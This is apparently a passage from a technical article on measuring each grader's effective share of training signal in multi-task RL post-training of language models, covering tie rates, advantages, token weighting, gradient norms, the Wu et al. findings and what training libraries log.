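| Completed answers | Differences in speed between tasks | A counter | Ties |
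| Retained groups | Ties | A comparison of stored rewards | Size of the advantages |
| Total absolute advantage | How the scores split, reward scale | A sum of stored numbers | Answer length, gradient size |
| Trained tokens | Answer length, masked tokens | A counter | Size of the advantages |
| Gradient norm | Size of each grader's pull on the parameters | A separate gradient for each grader | Whether the pull helps |

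The mix of sampled prompts can differ widely from the mix of retained groups. In the three-grader example, the ratio-preserving sampler has to draw 75% mathematics prompts for mathematics to make up 50% of the retained groups. Completed answers can also be dropped before the trainer checks for ties. By default, the open library prime-rl, described in Prime Intellect's *Training*, drops answers that began under a model version more than eight updates old, and time in the queue counts toward that limit. Tasks with long answers probably lose more answers this way, so even a count of completed answers can overstate their share of the mix.

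Whether long answers give a grader extra weight depends on the loss. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a trainer in the open library TRL, describes several versions. The original GRPO loss gives long answers no extra weight. DAPO's loss, as written for a single group, gives them extra weight only relative to other answers in that group. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so a task whose answers are twice as long gets about twice the weight. According to Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, prime-rl divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which also favours tasks with long answers. With either of the last two, anyone measuring the mix should multiply each answer's absolute advantage by its length before adding up the shares.

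Measuring the mix by advantages also leaves out any training that doesn't depend on reward. In prime-rl, one environment can use plain GRPO while another uses ECHO, which adds a loss for predicting tool output. A terminal task trained with ECHO could still influence the model through groups with equal rewards.

Gradient norms are the hardest to log. Trainers usually add up the gradients of all prompts and record one norm for the total, so a split by grader requires separate gradients. The obvious estimate is also biased. A gradient computed from a batch is the true average gradient plus sampling noise, and squaring its length adds the noise instead of cancelling it:

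expected squared norm = true squared norm + noise variance / number of answers.

A grader with a quarter as many answers has four times as much noise in its estimate, so rare graders look more influential than they are. Splitting the grader's prompts into two halves and taking the inner product of their gradients corrects this, because the noise in the two halves is independent and cancels on average.

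### Equal sampling, unequal gradients

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used this method to compare tasks. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on two sets of tasks:

- Four domains: contest-style programming (Code), Countdown, MATH, and questions about financial tables and text (FinQA).
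- Three mathematics tasks: basic sums (Arithmetic), MATH, and the harder problems of DeepScaleR.

Every task had the same chance of being sampled, and the model answered each prompt sixteen times. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, and any other answer earned 0. To save computation, the researchers measured gradients only in the model's last attention block. In Qwen2.5-3B, the first and middle blocks showed the same ranking of tasks, with more noise.

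With Qwen2.5-7B, Code's squared gradient norm was up to 15 times that of MATH, and Arithmetic's was up to 33 times that of the other mathematics tasks. Without squaring, the ratios are about 3.9 and 5.7. Code and MATH had equal shares of the prompts, but at the 15-fold gap, Code would account for 94% of the squared length of their summed gradient if the two gradients were at right angles.

Counting retained groups can be misleading. Arithmetic kept the largest gradient of the three tasks, even though the model ended at 99.2% on its test problems. At that pass rate, at most 12% of groups of sixteen contain both right and wrong answers, so anyone counting retained groups would conclude that Arithmetic had almost left the mix.

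Absolute advantages didn't explain the differences either. Within a task, the gradient norm rose and fell with the mean absolute advantage, but tasks with the same mean absolute advantage had very different norms, and MATH's were much smaller than FinQA's. Ties alone can't explain these gaps, because tied groups lower a task's mean absolute advantage along with its gradient. Bay and Yearick's formula for the update allows for them, because right and wrong answers can differ more in one task than in another. Wu and colleagues also found no consistent link between the gradient norm and average reward, prompt length or answer length, and attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks.

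### Do larger gradients mean faster learning?

A larger gradient on a task might be justified if the model were learning that task faster. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured learning gain, the average training reward over a window of steps after a given point minus the average over an equal window before it. The window was 75 steps for the four domains and 25 for mathematics. Code had the largest gradient but one of the lowest gains, and Arithmetic had the lowest gain of the mathematics tasks after the halfway point.

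This measure is limited because a task near its maximum reward can't gain much, and a task's reward can rise from training on other tasks. Still, a developer would want to notice when a task has little left to gain but keeps the largest gradient.

Wu and colleagues explain the mismatch with a result from optimisation theory. For certain well-behaved objectives, the squared gradient norm lies between 2μ and 2β times the remaining room for improvement, where μ and β are constants that depend on the objective's shape. These constants are fixed within a task, so the gradient and the room for improvement shrink together. They can differ between tasks, in which case comparing gradients doesn't show which task has more room for improvement. Language-model training may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the result makes the pattern plausible but doesn't prove its cause.

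They then let gradient size set the sampling. Their "gradient-proportional" rule gives each task a weight proportional to exp(gradient norm / η), with a minimum share of 10%. These are the average test accuracies with η = 0.01:

| Model | Four domains: equal → by gradient | Mathematics: equal → by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% → 50.5% | 63.3% → 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% → 46.1% | 55.6% → 55.2% |
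| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% → 60.5% | 69.7% → 66.0% |

Five of the six averages fell. In the four-domain runs, Countdown scores fell by 2 to 7.5 points, while Code scores rose by at most 1.5. These drops are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. With η = 0.1, the rule sampled the tasks almost equally, yet Llama's four-domain average was 2.9 points lower than in the equal-sampling run. That difference is presumably mostly noise, and only one of the five drops is larger. Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning.

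So a grader's share of the retained groups doesn't measure its influence on the parameters, and that influence doesn't measure how much the model is learning from the grader. All of these tasks used rule-based rewards on the same scale, so the experiments don't compare grader types. But they suggest that a model judge and an answer checker with equal shares of absolute advantage could produce very different gradients simply because they score different tasks.

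### What do training libraries log?

The documentation for three training systems shows how much a developer can learn without extra code:

| System | Share of tied groups | Available breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | One figure for the whole batch | Mean and spread of rewards by reward function |
| prime-rl | Not among its documented metrics | Most answer statistics by environment |
| Tinker | Not among its common metrics | Rewards, group number and tags for each answer |

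TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` can stay constant while one grader's ties rise and another's fall. TRL also reports statistics for each reward function, but these don't measure ties within groups because they are computed over the whole batch. For example, if a checker gives 1 to every answer on half its prompts and 0 to every answer on the other half, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 over the batch, even though every group is tied.

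Prime-rl comes closer to a breakdown by grader because it records answer statistics for each environment, and an environment usually includes its own grader. It also records each statistic for two subsets, "all" and "effective". If "effective" means the answers left after filtering, counting the answers in both subsets would show what share of each environment's answers was kept, but Prime Intellect lists no such count and doesn't define "effective" in its list of statistics. Prime-rl records the gradient norm as a single figure for all environments. It logs the realised mixing ratio, in samples and tokens, only for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.

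Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, writes a file with one line per answer. From the fields described in Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, a developer can calculate retention afterwards:

1. Collect the answers with the same iteration and group number.
2. Count the group as tied if all their total rewards are equal.
3. Use the tags to assign the group to a grader type.
4. Divide the untied groups by all groups, for each grader type and stage of training.

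This works only if the tags identify the grader and the file includes the groups that the trainer dropped.

Some smaller libraries log more statistics. retrain's *research guide* lists one rate for groups in which several answers tie and another for groups in which all of them do. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for diffusion models, also recommends tracking the mean standard deviation within groups, because it usually falls before the number of ties jumps. This is consistent with the binomial formula. When a task's pass rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the mean standard deviation in groups of eight falls by 27%, while the share of groups whose answers don't all tie falls by only 16%. Plotting the mean standard deviation separately for each grader would therefore show early which one is about to lose its share of the mix.

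### What do technical reports disclose?

Reports on large models tend to describe the planned mix in more detail than the effective one. Even *Apriel-Reasoner*, which describes its graders and its target and completed shares in unusual detail, omits the shares after filtering. The *OmniFysics* report omits the number of prompts in each category, and *INTELLECT-3* omits the data mix.

The report on Olmo 3 (2025), an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, plots the share of the batch with non-zero advantages. This is the right quantity to measure, but the plot covers a run on mathematics alone. It therefore shows how many answers provided no training signal, but can't show how the mix shifted between domains.

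Papers about multi-task training report more about the effective mix. Ramesh and colleagues plotted each task's share of the batch, and Yu, Zheng and colleagues published enough figures on PAC for readers to estimate its effective mix. But both teams used verifiable rewards, so neither paper shows how a model judge's share changes relative to an answer checker's.

### A minimal reporting table

A short table could close most of this gap. It would have one column for each grader type and give every figure for at least two stages of training. Here it is for the three-grader example, with groups of eight and advantages divided by σ. The example needs one more assumption: answers average 2,000 tokens for mathematics, 4,000 for code and 1,000 for writing, whatever their scores. Each cell gives the early figure, then the later one:

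| Measure | Maths, answer checker | Code, unit tests | Writing, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset prompts | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Sampled prompts | 50% → 50% | 30% → 30% | 20% → 20% |
| Completed answers | 50% → 50% | 30% → 30% | 20% → 20% |
| Retained groups | 53% → 25% | 27% → 45% | 21% → 30% |
| Absolute advantage | 57% → 22% | 25% → 51% | 18% → 27% |
| Trained tokens | 45% → 20% | 46% → 69% | 9% → 11% |
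| Absolute advantage × tokens | 49% → 16% | 43% → 74% | 8% → 10% |
| *Tie rate within the grader's own groups* | 1% → 66% | 17% → 1% | 2% → 2% |

In the later state, the judge's share is above its planned 20% when measured by retained groups, but far below it when measured by absolute advantage times tokens. Saying that the judge's influence "grew to 30%" would therefore be misleading for a run whose loss sums over the tokens in the batch. After filtering, code's share is higher than planned on every measure.

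A real table should also divide the ties into full marks, zero and other scores. The 66% for mathematics and the early 17% for code need opposite responses, because the model has mastered most mathematics problems but still fails many programming tasks. The table omits the gradient norm because it can't be calculated from a formula, but a developer could measure it at a few checkpoints, using one block of the model as Wu and colleagues did.

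### Rewards from several graders

The table assumes one grader per group. When a reward adds up several terms, counting groups by dataset label can credit the wrong grader. Suppose the later run uses plain GRPO with 512 prompts and penalises long answers. Of the 256 mathematics groups, 86 contain both right and wrong answers, and 170 are entirely correct. If the length penalty makes rewards unequal in half of those 170, another 85 groups have a reward gradient. Mathematics then supplies 40% of the groups with a gradient when counted by label, but the answer checker accounts for only 20% and the length penalty for the other 20%.

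When several terms vary in the same group, the trainer can divide the credit with covariances. If the total reward r is the sum of terms r₁, r₂ and so on, each including its weight, then

share of term j = covariance(rⱼ, r) / variance(r),

calculated over the answers in one group. The shares always add up to 1. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and two of those four lose 0.1 for length. The checker's share is 105% and the length penalty's is −5%. The negative share shows that the penalty works against correctness in this group by narrowing the gap between right and wrong answers. If all eight answers are correct and two lose 0.1, length has a share of 100%.

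To get the shares for a whole batch, the trainer can multiply each group's shares by its total absolute advantage and add up the results. This takes little compute, but the trainer must store every reward term separately for each answer, not just the total reward.

Gradients can be divided into shares in the same way. A grader's share is the inner product of its gradient with the combined gradient, divided by the combined gradient's squared length. These shares also add up to 1 if each grader's gradient includes its weight in the batch. A negative share means that the update works against that grader, which a comparison of norms can't reveal.

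### One average for a whole run

Averaging over a run can hide the drift. If the three-grader run spends half its steps in the early state and half in the later one, the average shares of retained groups are 39%, 36% and 25%. These seem to differ only mildly from 50/30/20, although the answer checker's share fell by half between the two states.

Tie rates can change this much within a short run. In *Active RLOO*, a Stanford course report, Liu found that the share of Countdown groups with equal rewards rose from about 22% to about 60% in 100 steps. The run used four answers per prompt and a method closely related to GRPO. If Countdown shared the batch equally with a task that always kept 80% of its groups, Countdown's share of all retained groups would fall from 49% to 33%. If ties rose steadily, its average share over the 100 steps would be about 42%.

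An average can also hide movement in both directions. In the PAC run, logic's share of absolute advantage was 40% at the start, 69% in the third block of fifty steps and 14% at the end. The mean of these three figures is 41%, close to the starting share.

Single-step figures, by contrast, are noisy. With 512 retained groups, the measured share of a grader whose true share is 25% will typically be off by about two percentage points by chance. Averaging over ten steps reduces this error to 0.6 points, which is small enough to see the shifts in these examples, and the window is still short enough not to blur them.
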